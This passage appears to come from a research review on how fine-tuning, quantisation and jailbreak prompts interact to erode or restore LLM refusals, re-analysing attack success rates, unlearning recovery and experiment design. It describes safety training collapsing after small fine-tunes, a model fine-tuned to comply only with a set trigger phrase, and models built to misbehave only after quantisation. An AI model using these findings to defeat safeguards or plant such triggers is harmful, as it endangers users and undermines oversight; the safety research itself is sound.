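Newer work shows that fine-tuning on very few examples can undo safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, using 256 examples in one version and about 10,000 in another. Both versions then had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of plain harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples, the ASR was 85.7% in the 256-example version and 59.6% in the 10,000-example version. The same fine-tuning raised the ordinary Instruct model's ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%, so the 256-example safety training gave no lasting protection. These figures are averages over two random seeds.

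Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as comparatively mild. That description fits Qwen2.5-7B, whose 256-example version reached an ASR of 72.4% while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%. It fits Llama less well, since the MMLU score of its 256-example version fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, a drop equal to a third of its original lead over random guessing.

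With 100 examples, LoRA did much less damage. It raised the ASR of the two safety-trained Llama versions to 24.5% and 11.0%, and lowered that of the ordinary Instruct model to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the ASRs were 58.8%, 31.2% and 44.8% respectively.

Guo and colleagues' study also lacks the jailbreak cells, p001 and p101. They tested the 10,000-example version on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, where its ASR rose from 9.5% to 53.0%. But they do not present this as a jailbreak version of the HEx-PHI requests, so these results can't fill the missing cells.

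### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a fault in "routing". In their account, the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

A rival explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few training examples happen to push the weights against the safety training. To test it, the researchers used two methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. With the first method, the ASR of the three Llama versions was still 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, it was 62% to 71%, and the 10,000-example version had a higher ASR than with random examples. Gradient conflict can worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it.

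The first piece of evidence for routing concerns how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, Guo and colleagues calculated

F = average of g·gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to one harmful request. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, a small step of length α in the most sensitive direction changes the model's refusal behaviour by roughly ½λα². After training on 100 Alpaca examples, λ grew 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the final layer, while it fell in the middle layers. In a control that used science questions instead of refusals, the final-layer increase was only 1.2-fold.

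Part of that increase would be expected under almost any explanation, because the gradient g is small when a model is nearly certain to refuse and larger otherwise. λ should therefore rise once refusals become unlikely. The concentration in the final layers is more useful for distinguishing between explanations.

The researchers also decoded each layer's internal state as if it came from the last layer, and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and finished higher. This supports the claim that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it.

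Finally, they copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. This is weak evidence of where the fault lies, because the final layer's state largely determines the first word of the reply, wherever the damage occurred. Copying states from earlier layers restored less. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers turned a safe state back into compliance. However, those layers could also use uncorrected states at other positions in the prompt, so the test does not completely isolate their effect.

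In the result most clearly relevant to jailbreak prompts, Guo and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began each reply with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the 256-example version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the 10,000-example version. Before the Alpaca training, both versions had an ASR of 0% without the supplied refusal. If the ASR would also have been 0% with it, the interaction contrasts between fine-tuning and the supplied refusal are about −51 and −57 points.

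Most of the damage from fine-tuning therefore depended on how the reply began. A jailbreak prompt that gets the model to start by complying would overlap with that damage and might add little to it. A prompt that disguises the subject of the request could still add a good deal, because the model apparently recognises harmful requests as it did before fine-tuning.

### Testing both kinds of prompt

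In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) published enough figures to compare the original and fine-tuned models on both plain requests and jailbreak prompts, although the two sets of prompts did not contain the same underlying requests. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful. They tested each model on 400 plain requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and on 280 prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a public jailbreak benchmark. In a separate test, they used three automated attacks to search for prompts that would succeed against each model.

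The table gives the ASR in each case. The contrasts, calculated here from those rates, use the HarmBench results as the plain cells.

| Fine-tuning data | Plain requests (%) | JailbreakV-28k (%) | Contrast (points) | Average of three attacks (%) | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 15.0 | | 18.8 | |
| Alpaca | 17.5 | 15.4 | −0.1 | 20.4 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 17.0 | 14.6 | −0.4 | 20.0 | +1.2 |
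| Legal | 17.5 | 15.4 | −0.1 | 21.7 | +2.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 17.8 | 15.0 | −0.8 | 21.7 | +2.2 |
| Harmful set "LAT" | 57.0 | 61.8 | +6.8 | 42.5 | −16.3 |
| Harmful set "CB" | 62.3 | 72.1 | +11.9 | 61.7 | −2.4 |

Fine-tuning on the four harmless datasets had almost no effect and almost no interaction with the jailbreak prompts. Training on the cybersecurity data changed the outcome for a net three of the 400 plain requests. Under attack, the legal and cybersecurity models showed the largest increases of the four, at 2.9 points. Each attack used only about 80 requests, so this is a difference of two or three requests per attack.

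Differences in training may explain why Alpaca had a small effect in Pandey and colleagues' study, while Guo and colleagues found a collapse in the same base model. Pandey and colleagues used LoRA and stopped once the training loss reached 1.3, which may have ended the run before much damage occurred. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, the Instruct model showed no harm after 100 examples but had an ASR of 44.8% after 5,000, which suggests that the amount of training could explain the difference.

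For the harmful datasets, the direction of the interaction depends on which jailbreak test is used for the other two cells. The contrasts for the CB and LAT models are both positive with JailbreakV-28k and both negative with the automated attacks. If the four rates in each contrast are independent, the 95% interval with JailbreakV-28k is roughly 3 to 21 points for the CB model and includes zero for the LAT model.

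Neither comparison isolates the effect of the jailbreak wording. The original model complied slightly less often with JailbreakV-28k than with plain HarmBench requests, so either the wording had little effect on this model or the underlying requests were easier to refuse. After CB training, the model complied more often with JailbreakV-28k (72.1% against 62.3%), but this could also be because the training data resembled the JailbreakV-28k requests more closely. The automated attacks are adaptive, with five attempts per attack, so their success rate also depends on how well each search worked.

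### What in the training data does the damage

Pandey and colleagues mainly wanted to know which properties of a dataset make the resulting model vulnerable. They measured 13 properties and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each one and the ASR under the automated attacks. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and −1 if they are opposite.

| Property of the dataset | Correlation with ASR |
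|---|---|
| Length of responses | +0.71 |
| Toxicity of prompts | +0.71 |
| Toxicity of responses | +0.70 |
| Variety of words in prompts | +0.61 |
| Positive sentiment of prompts | −0.66 |
| Variety of words in responses | −0.71 |

All six have published p-values below 0.01, but those values match a sample of 18, which counts each of the six datasets three times, once per attack. The three results for each dataset come from the same model, so they are not independent. With a sample of six, a correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value above 0.1, even before correcting for the 13 properties tested.

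The two harmful datasets also differ from the others in several ways. Their responses average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 in the Alpaca, engineering and legal sets, and their prompts are far more toxic. Any property that separates the harmful datasets from the harmless ones will correlate with ASR, whether or not it makes the model less safe. Response length, for example, would correlate with ASR even if fine-tuning on long answers to harmless questions had no effect on safety.

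Pandey and colleagues then used causal mediation analysis to test whether these properties act by changing the model's internal representations. They estimate that prompt toxicity has a total effect of 0.88, of which 0.82 passes through such changes. This calculation assumes that no other factor influences the dataset property, the internal change and the ASR together, which is not justified because the six datasets differ in subject, size and purpose. A more convincing test would change a single property of one dataset, for example by shortening its responses.

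*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports an experiment closer to that design. The researchers replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly, a similar dataset, with Llama-3.2-1B's own answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned the model on them with five random seeds. The resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved slightly after the first pass through the data but ended a little below its starting level.

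This control makes it unlikely that the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as adding LoRA matrices or loading the model in four bits, caused most of the damage. The new answers evidently mattered, but it is less clear whether this was because of their content or only because of how much they changed the weights. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change the weights less. Researchers would have to compare models whose weights had changed by the same amount to separate the two explanations.

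In the same experiments, harmfulness rates varied between training runs. After four epochs of fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The ranges at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of temperature. Repeated tests of a single model also gave more varied results after fine-tuning than before.

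Seed variation need not distort the interaction contrast as much as it distorts the individual compliance rates. If one seed raises harmful compliance by nine points on both plain and jailbreak prompts, the increase cancels out of p101 − p100, provided that both figures come from the same fine-tuned model. Only variation that affects the two kinds of prompt differently remains. This study can't be used to estimate that variation because the jailbreak cells are again missing. It used the 440 basic requests in SORRY-Bench but left out the benchmark's reworded versions, which could have served as the jailbreak prompts.

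Fine-tuning through a company's own service can have a different outcome. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data, it became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the process, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself.

### When plain requests already succeed

Fine-tuning sometimes raises the attack success rate (ASR) so much that adding a jailbreak prompt can increase it only slightly. If the ASR without a jailbreak prompt is 85.7%, adding one can raise it by at most 14.3 percentage points.

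| Fine-tuned model | Plain ASR before (%) | Plain ASR after (%) | Most a jailbreak prompt could add (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 harmful examples (Qi and colleagues) | 1.8 | 91.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 with 256 safety examples, then 100 from Alpaca (Guo and colleagues) | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| The same, using LoRA (Guo and colleagues) | 0 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1, harmful set "CB" (Pandey and colleagues) | 17.0 | 62.3 | 37.8 |

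If a jailbreak prompt had raised the ASR of the 256-example model from 0% to 30% before the Alpaca training, this limit alone would make the contrast negative. The fine-tuned model would still be more harmful with or without the jailbreak prompt, so the negative contrast would not be evidence that fine-tuning protects against jailbreaks.

Data from Pandey and colleagues show a similar pattern. One of their attacks alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it is not a jailbreak prompt in the narrow sense. It succeeded against the original model 62.5% of the time. After 500 training steps on the two harmful datasets, it succeeded 70.0% and 68.8% of the time, a gain of only 6 to 8 points. Training on the same datasets raised the success rate of plain requests by 40 and 45 points. The comparison is rough because the request lists and training checkpoints differ, but the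 gap is very large.

These rates stopped well short of 100%, which suggests that the practical maximum was lower. About a quarter of the requests in the automated attacks concerned copyright, and most of those asked for song lyrics or long passages from novels. A model may fail to supply such text because it has not memorised it. After training on the CB data, one attack succeeded on 93% of the crime requests but only 29% of the copyright ones. When a list mixes both kinds of request, the average can level off around 75% even though the model refuses almost nothing.

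Heavy fine-tuning can further limit the attack success rate (ASR) by damaging the model. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the 256-example Llama version had an ASR of 85.7% after 100 Alpaca examples but 74.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score fell from 52.5% to 30.6%, not far above guessing. Some of the apparent recovery in safety may just be the model losing its ability to give useful answers, harmful or otherwise.

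A graded measure can still detect changes after a yes-or-no measure has levelled off. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* scored the toxicity of replies that complied with requests for hate speech. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of those replies. In Llama-3.2-1B, more replies complied, but their average toxicity barely changed. The simplest remedy is to test models that still refuse most plain requests, such as the LoRA version in the table, because they leave ample room for a jailbreak prompt to show an effect.

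### Fine-tuning for safety

Fine-tuning can also strengthen refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca instructions and used the result to fine-tune three models that had little prior safety training. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make replies to harmful requests substantially safer, with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

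If safety fine-tuning also reduces the extra harm that jailbreak prompts cause, the interaction contrast is negative. A negative contrast is easy to get when the ASR for plain requests is already near 0%. Suppose safety training cuts the odds of a harmful reply tenfold for every kind of prompt. A plain ASR of 2% falls to 0.2%, and a jailbreak ASR of 40% falls to 6.3%. The contrast is about −32 points, although there is no interaction on the odds scale. The drop is valuable to anyone deploying the model, but it doesn't show that the training had an effect specific to jailbreaks.

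Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, and expected that skilled attackers would still find ways around their models' refusals. They found that models whose safety examples were questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were instructions. An equal mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. If refusals transfer imperfectly from questions to instructions, they may transfer even less well to jailbreak prompts. Safety training on plain requests could then lower p100 a great deal but p101 only slightly, widening the gap between them.

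Qi and colleagues deliberately widened that gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they included a set phrase. The fine-tuned model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% with the phrase. They do not report how the original model responded to the phrase. If the phrase had no effect on that model, the interaction effect is +59 percentage points, and a safety test that used only plain requests would have missed nearly all of it.

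## Fine-tuning and quantisation combined, and why their order matters

A model can be both fine-tuned and quantised in three ways. A developer can fine-tune it in 16 bits and then quantise the result. A developer with less memory can quantise first and then train a LoRA adapter (the small matrices B and A) on top of the rounded weights. A developer who wants a single small file can then merge that adapter into the rounded weights and quantise again. Papers use "fine-tuned and quantised" for all three, although the resulting weights differ.

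In the table, Q stands for quantisation, W for the original weights, D for the update from fine-tuning in 16 bits, and D* for the update that an adapter learns on rounded weights. The last column shows the result for a single weight of 0.42 when training adds 0.04 and the quantisation grid has a step of 0.1.

| Procedure | Final weights | Rounding error they contain | The example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
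| Fine-tune, then quantise | Q(W + D) | The error from rounding the fine-tuned weights | 0.46, stored as 0.5 |
| Quantise, then train an adapter | Q(W) + D* | The error from rounding the original weights | 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44 |
| Merge the adapter and quantise again | Q(Q(W) + D*) | Both the original error and a new one | 0.44, stored as 0.4 |

Quantising the original model without fine-tuning it also stores this weight as 0.4. Compared with that quantised model, fine-tuning changes the weight by 0.10, 0.04 or not at all, depending on the procedure.

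Merging and requantising is the procedure most likely to lose a small update. When a developer quantises fine-tuned weights for the first time, rounding erases some updates and enlarges others, so the average change across many weights roughly survives. But weights that were quantised before training start exactly on grid points. If training raises a large group of them by 0.02, which is less than half the distance to the next point, they all round back to where they started. This assumes that the second quantisation uses the same grid. A different method or scale would move the grid points and make the loss harder to predict.

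*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes that earlier studies consistently find harm from quantisation-aware training but have mixed results for post-training quantisation. According to Le, Kharinaev and colleagues found QLoRA especially unsafe and some training-based variants worse than uncensored models. But a QLoRA model is both fine-tuned and quantised (p110), while a GPTQ model is only quantised (p010), so the fine-tuning alone could explain why QLoRA is less safe. To isolate the effect of quantisation, a researcher would compare QLoRA with a full-precision LoRA model trained on the same data (p100).

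### AQUA-LLM: does quantisation help after fine-tuning?

In *AQUA-LLM*, Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025) tested six small open models in four versions: original, quantised, fine-tuned, and "fine-tuned quantised". Despite its name, the last version follows the merging procedure. The researchers quantised each model to 4-bit NF4, trained LoRA matrices on it for 60 steps, and merged the matrices and model into a single 4-bit file. The training data were multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, either 850 from the CyberMetric benchmark or 116 from the CyberBench benchmark.

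GPT-3.5 wrote 50 or 100 adversarial prompts about cybercrime to test the safety of each version, and a second call to GPT-3.5 judged the replies. None of the prompts were plain requests, so the four versions fill the cells p001, p011, p101 and p111. The table gives averages over the six models. The paper gives only one average ASR for each version without fine-tuning, so the table repeats it in both ASR columns.

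| Version | CyberMetric accuracy (%) | CyberMetric ASR (%) | CyberBench accuracy (%) | CyberBench ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 52.3 | 69.8 | 52.3 |
| Quantised | about 67 | 77.9 | about 67 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 98.8 | 76.3 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Fine-tuned quantised | 98.3 | 71.6 | 94.9 | 64.6 |

From the unrounded averages, the interaction contrasts are:

CyberMetric: 71.58 − 76.25 − 77.92 + 52.25 = −30.3 points

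CyberBench: 64.58 − 84.08 − 77.92 + 52.25 = −45.2 points

On these averages, fine-tuning and quantisation have a crossover interaction, meaning that each reverses the direction of the other's effect. Quantisation raises the ASR by 25.7 points without fine-tuning but lowers it by 4.7 or 19.5 points in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning raises the ASR by 24.0 or 31.8 points at full precision but lowers it by 6.3 or 13.3 points in quantised models. No monotone rescaling of the ASR could remove either reversal.

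The results vary widely between models. Without fine-tuning, quantisation raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 5% to 80% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 5% to 76%, while the ASR of the other four models rose by 9 to 18 points. The first two therefore account for almost three-quarters of the average rise. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the exceptions Gungor and colleagues mention, in which quantisation did not lower the ASR after fine-tuning, so it shows no crossover. The averages in the paper's text also don't match its table of individual models, where the means are 46.3% for the originals and 79.5% for the quantised versions. With those means, the contrasts would be −37.8 and −52.7 points.

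Chance could explain the smaller reversal, on CyberMetric, but probably not the one on CyberBench. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes that researchers usually run such fine-tuning experiments only once because of the cost. In its tests, changing only the random seed moved the harmfulness rate by nine points. Gungor and colleagues report no repeated runs. If each run in AQUA-LLM varied by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, the difference between two averages of six models would have a standard error of about 3 points, including chance variation in the prompts GPT-3.5 wrote. The 95% interval for quantisation's effect after fine-tuning would then run from roughly −11 to +2 points for CyberMetric and from −26 to −13 for CyberBench.

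Gungor and colleagues suggest that quantisation may act as regularisation when combined with fine-tuning, stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely. The accuracy figures fit this idea, because the fine-tuned quantised models scored 0.5 and 2.3 points lower than those that were only fine-tuned. The attack results fit it less well. Fine-tuning made full-precision models more vulnerable, so a weaker version of the same training should have left the quantised models' ASR near its starting value of 77.9% or raised it, but it fell to 71.6% and 64.6%. Training must have affected the quantised models differently, perhaps by compensating for some of the rounding error.

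The narrow training task is another possible explanation. A model trained to answer exam questions by picking an option may reply to harmful prompts just as briefly, leaving the judge little text to rate as harmful. DeepSeek-R1-Distill had an ASR of 83% originally and 92% after quantisation, but only 71% to 76% after full-precision fine-tuning on these questions. If such training makes models answer alike whatever their starting point, it also removes most of the difference that quantisation made before. The contrast would then be strongly negative even if quantisation had no protective effect. In the CyberMetric result, 25.7 of the 30.3 points come from the models without fine-tuning.

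Differences in procedure make the cause harder to identify. Gungor and colleagues saved the full-precision fine-tuned models in GGUF format without stating the number of bits, and they give the number of training steps only for the quantised models. Training length could matter, since earlier studies disagree about whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful. To test the regularisation idea, a researcher could fine-tune 16-bit models whose weights contain added random errors as large as the rounding error from quantisation, using several seeds and one fixed set of prompts. If regularisation is the cause, these models should also become harder to attack. Measuring reply length and over-refusal would show whether they refuse more often or only give shorter replies.

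### Harmful fine-tuning of a quantised model

Le tested much more damaging training data in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, a short AAAI conference paper published in March 2026. He trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on a GPTQ version of it, using 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

The full-precision model ended with an ASR of 89.4%, and the GPTQ model with 83.7%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of their replies almost equally, at 4.82 and 4.80 out of 5. The quantised model was slightly less harmful in this comparison, although Le introduces the work by warning that 4-bit quantisation can substantially degrade safety.

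Both published rates are consistent with a list of 520 requests, which would make the gap between them 30 requests. Chance in the choice of requests would not usually produce a gap that large. However, Le reports only one training run per model, and a different random seed could have changed either rate by several percentage points.

The two rates fill p100 and p110, and Le does not report the models before fine-tuning. The contrast is therefore

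−5.8 − (p010 − p000)

If GPTQ alone had no effect on the chat model, the contrast is −5.8 points. If GPTQ alone raised the ASR by 5 points, the contrast is −10.8, and if it lowered the ASR by more than 5.8 points, the contrast is positive. An ASR near 90% also leaves little room for quantisation to raise it further. Le is mainly interested in ways to repair such models, and testing the two original models on the same list would take little extra work.

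### The same changes in both orders

Both Gungor and colleagues and Le quantised before fine-tuning, so neither study can show whether the order matters. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of that question. It tested 417 combinations of ten methods, mainly on Llama-3 8B. The methods belong to three groups: knowledge editing, which replaces individual facts; compression, by quantisation or by pruning (setting some weights to zero); and machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge. Each method has a success score between 0 and 1.

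If s₁₂ is the score when change 1 comes first and s₂₁ is the score when change 2 comes first, the two measures for a single compression level are

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁₂, s₂₁)

order sensitivity = |s₁₂ − s₂₁|

The paper's formula for the first measure gives the minimum, but its text describes the best case and its published values match the maximum. For a range of compression levels, Kolbeinsson and colleagues use the corresponding areas above and between the two curves.

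Order-free error measures how well the better order works. An unlearning method that fails on its own will also score badly in combination, so this error does not measure interaction.

If the order of fine-tuning and quantisation changes the result, at least one order must show an interaction. Each change has the same separate effect whichever comes first, so the predicted combined effect is the same for both orders. The difference between the two results therefore equals the difference between their interaction contrasts, which measure how far each result departs from the prediction. This holds on every measurement scale. However, an interaction does not imply that order matters, because both orders can depart from the prediction by the same amount.

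The following results are for 4-bit quantisation. The first three rows show how often edits succeeded, so higher is better. The last row shows accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after unlearning with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Lower is better for this row, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method and measure | Method alone | Method, then GPTQ | GPTQ, then method | Method, then AWQ | AWQ, then method |
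|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by fine-tuning (%) | 99 | 79 | 44 | 95 | 99 |
| Edits by LoRA (%) | 100 | 58 | 21 | 91 | 100 |
| Edits by MEMIT, an editing method (%) | 89 | 84 | 81 | 93 | 92 |
| WMDP accuracy after RMU (%) | 29 | 27 | 45 | 29 | 27 |

The original model scored 58% on WMDP. GPTQ alone reduced this to 56%, and unlearning with RMU alone reduced it to 29%. If the effects were additive, the two together would give 29 + 56 − 58 = 27%. Applying RMU first gives 27%, so the contrast (the difference from the additive prediction) is zero. Applying GPTQ first gives 45%, a contrast of +18 points. A study that tested only one order could therefore report no interaction or a large one, depending on the order.

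With AWQ, the order hardly affected unlearning, so the effect of the order depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. Edits by fine-tuning and LoRA worked better when made before GPTQ but after AWQ.

In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' experiments, "quantising first" means quantising, fine-tuning and then quantising again, because they compressed the model again after each edit or round of unlearning. They compared this with fine-tuning and then quantising. The GPTQ results are what one would expect if the second rounding cancelled small updates. But AWQ also rounds the weights twice and shows no such loss, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

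RMU's settings may have mattered more. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that most settings either left the model unchanged or badly damaged it, and they chose theirs through a search on Llama-3 8B. Settings that suit the original model may be too weak for a version quantised with GPTQ. The model that kept more hazardous knowledge also kept more general knowledge, scoring 58% on MMLU compared with 53% in the other order, as expected if RMU had changed it less. The order effect was 1 point at eight bits, 18 at four and 6 at three, so it did not grow steadily with compression.

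These failures did not show up in general quality scores. When the researchers combined MEMIT with light pruning, the MMLU score was 59% in both orders, but edits succeeded 70% of the time when editing came first and 95% when pruning came first.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied pruning, MEMIT and RMU in all six orders to both the base and chat versions of Llama-3 8B. The two orders that began with pruning left WMDP accuracy at 31% to 35%, while the other four lowered it to 26% to 28%. Pruning before unlearning cannot be the sole reason for this difference, because one of the four successful orders was editing, then pruning, then unlearning. They nevertheless recommend compressing first, then unlearning, then editing, although that order was the second worst of the six for unlearning in both versions of the model.

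The study measured facts and hazardous knowledge but not refusals or responses to jailbreak prompts. It shows that the order of two changes can affect whether they interact, but the size and direction of the effect on refusals remain unknown.

### Knowledge that returns after quantisation

Developers can't avoid these problems just by always unlearning before quantising. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that quantising an unlearned model to four bits can restore the removed knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites a recovery of up to 83% from their work, and *QUAIL* (2026) reports more than 80% in some of its own settings.

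*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that on MUSE News, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles, unlearned models kept an average of about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after 4-bit quantisation. Unless quantisation adds knowledge to the original model, the interaction contrast is at least +41 points. If quantisation reduces the original model's knowledge at all, as it usually does, the interaction is also a crossover.

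Recovery does not always occur, however. *Forgetting That Sticks* found it in every gradient-based method it tested, but the gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests, RMU followed by 4-bit GPTQ left WMDP accuracy near chance. Gradient difference, another unlearning method in the same study, failed after pruning. It had lowered WMDP accuracy to 26%, but removing 45% of the weights brought accuracy back to 46%, close to the 50% of an equally pruned model without unlearning. The quantisation results for gradient difference are hard to interpret because those models were badly damaged even at eight bits.

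One explanation for the recovery is that unlearning changes the weights too little to survive quantisation. On Llama-3.1-8B, *Forgetting That Sticks* calculates that even a large gradient changes each weight by only about 10⁻⁶, while the grid points of NF4 are about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, only about one in 840 moves to a new point, and the rest round to the same values as in the quantised original. But over nine million weights still move, each about 840 times as far as intended. This preserves the average update, so the small size of the changes does not prove that quantisation will undo the forgetting.

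*Quantization-Robust Unlearning* instead attributes the failure to the shape of the loss. After unlearning, the weights lie in a narrow basin, where a small error of any kind can undo the forgetting, while the model's other knowledge lies in a flatter region and survives. The two explanations require different remedies. We could distinguish between them with the test suggested earlier for fine-tuned models, which adds the original model's rounding error without rounding again. If the knowledge still returns, lost updates cannot be the cause.

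Most of the published remedies make the update larger or more concentrated:

- Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and put all the unlearning into LoRA adapters, so that the combined update is large enough to survive rounding.
- *QUAIL* adds a penalty during training when the unlearned model's output scores are too close to those of the model it is meant to leave behind. It reports much less recovery at four bits on news, books and a set of misinformation from Twitter.
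- *Forgetting That Sticks* changes only the parts of the model that it identifies as storing the fact, and sets a minimum size for each change. It describes survival as guaranteed, but a minimum chosen for one 4-bit grid may be too small for a coarser one.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) shows that quantisation can affect the same unlearning method differently on different data. After 4-bit quantisation, the score for remembered knowledge rose by almost half on MUSE News, from 19.4 to 28.8, but fell from 30.9 to 25.5 on MUSE Books. The paper describes both results as preserving low memorisation.

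If quantisation can undo unlearning, quantising a fine-tuned model might also undo some of the safety harm from fine-tuning, because rounding can erase an update that weakens refusals as easily as one that removes knowledge. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantisation step to restore safety after fine-tuning. AQUA-LLM cannot show whether ordinary quantisation has the same effect, because it never quantises a model that was fine-tuned at full precision.

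### Why separate comparisons are not enough

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, tested fine-tuned models and quantised models under the same kind of attack. Gungor and colleagues cite the work as evidence about combining the two, but its results include no model that was both fine-tuned and quantised.

Kumar and colleagues used 50 harmful requests and an automated search in which GPT-4o rewrote each prompt until the model complied or the search ran out of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an ASR of 64%. Hermes 3, a model that they list as fine-tuned from it, reached 100%, while a 4-bit GGUF version of the original fell to 42%. The contrast for a 4-bit version of Hermes 3 would be

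p111 − 100 − 42 + 64 = p111 − 78

The missing rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the contrast could range from −78 to +22 points. For SQLCoder, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 that reached only 68%, the range is −56 to +44. At two bits, the original Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 86%, so the additive prediction for Hermes 3 becomes 122%. The contrast must be negative even if the quantised Hermes 3 complies with every request.

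The separate effects are uncertain too. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 38%, 26 points below the original, while Llama 2's ASR rose by 12 points. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the share of harmful replies by at most 1.2 points. Kumar and colleagues used 50 requests and a new search for each model, so chance could explain part of their larger changes. They also ran the quantised models on an Apple M2 Pro computer and the others on a cloud server, so software differences may have contributed. They suggest that moderate quantisation might improve safety, but such large changes at 8 bits make it difficult to attribute the 4-bit result to rounding.

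Some of their fine-tuning comparisons also change more than one thing. They compare CodeLlama with Llama 2's chat model but list CodeLlama as a descendant of the base model, Llama2-7B. Any difference therefore includes the effect of the chat model's safety training, which CodeLlama did not inherit.

No study that crosses all three factors emerged from two searches of preprints from mid-2025 onwards, although the searches were not exhaustive. The closest studies each cover part of the design:

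| Study | Cells tested | Interaction they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Gungor and colleagues | p001, p011, p101, p111 | Fine-tuning and quantisation, with jailbreak prompts only |
| Pandey and colleagues | p000, p001, p100, p101 | Fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts, at full precision |
| Kaya | p000, p001, p010, p011 | Quantisation and jailbreak prompts, without fine-tuning |
| Kumar and colleagues | p001, p011, p101 | None |
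| Le | p100, p110 | None |

Together these studies fill all eight cells, but combining their figures would not give a three-way contrast. Three of them tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with adversarial prompts before any fine-tuning or quantisation. Its ASR was 5% in Gungor and colleagues' table, 15% on Pandey and colleagues' fixed prompts and 64% under Kumar and colleagues' search. These figures should describe the same cell of the same model, but their 59-point range is larger than any contrast calculated here from a complete set of four cells.

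Agnihotri, Xu and Vath note in *Jagged Robustness* (2026) that a developer can deliberately build a model that misbehaves only after quantisation. Even perfectly consistent separate tests could therefore miss an unsafe combination, so the quantised model needs its own safety test.

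## Designing an experiment that can detect an interaction

In the missing three-factor study, a researcher might fine-tune a model on customer-service dialogues and then round its weights to four bits. The study would test whether rounding harms the fine-tuned model more than the original, and whether a jailbreak prompt changes the answer. Several design choices can create a false interaction or hide a real one.

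### Fixing the question and the scale

The researcher should choose one main outcome, one contrast and one scale before seeing any replies. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to sample sizes in animal research, also starts with the objective and the primary endpoint, because the number of subjects depends on them. Here the outcome could be whether a reply is harmful, and the main contrast could be the interaction between fine-tuning and quantisation on jailbreak prompts, measured in percentage points.

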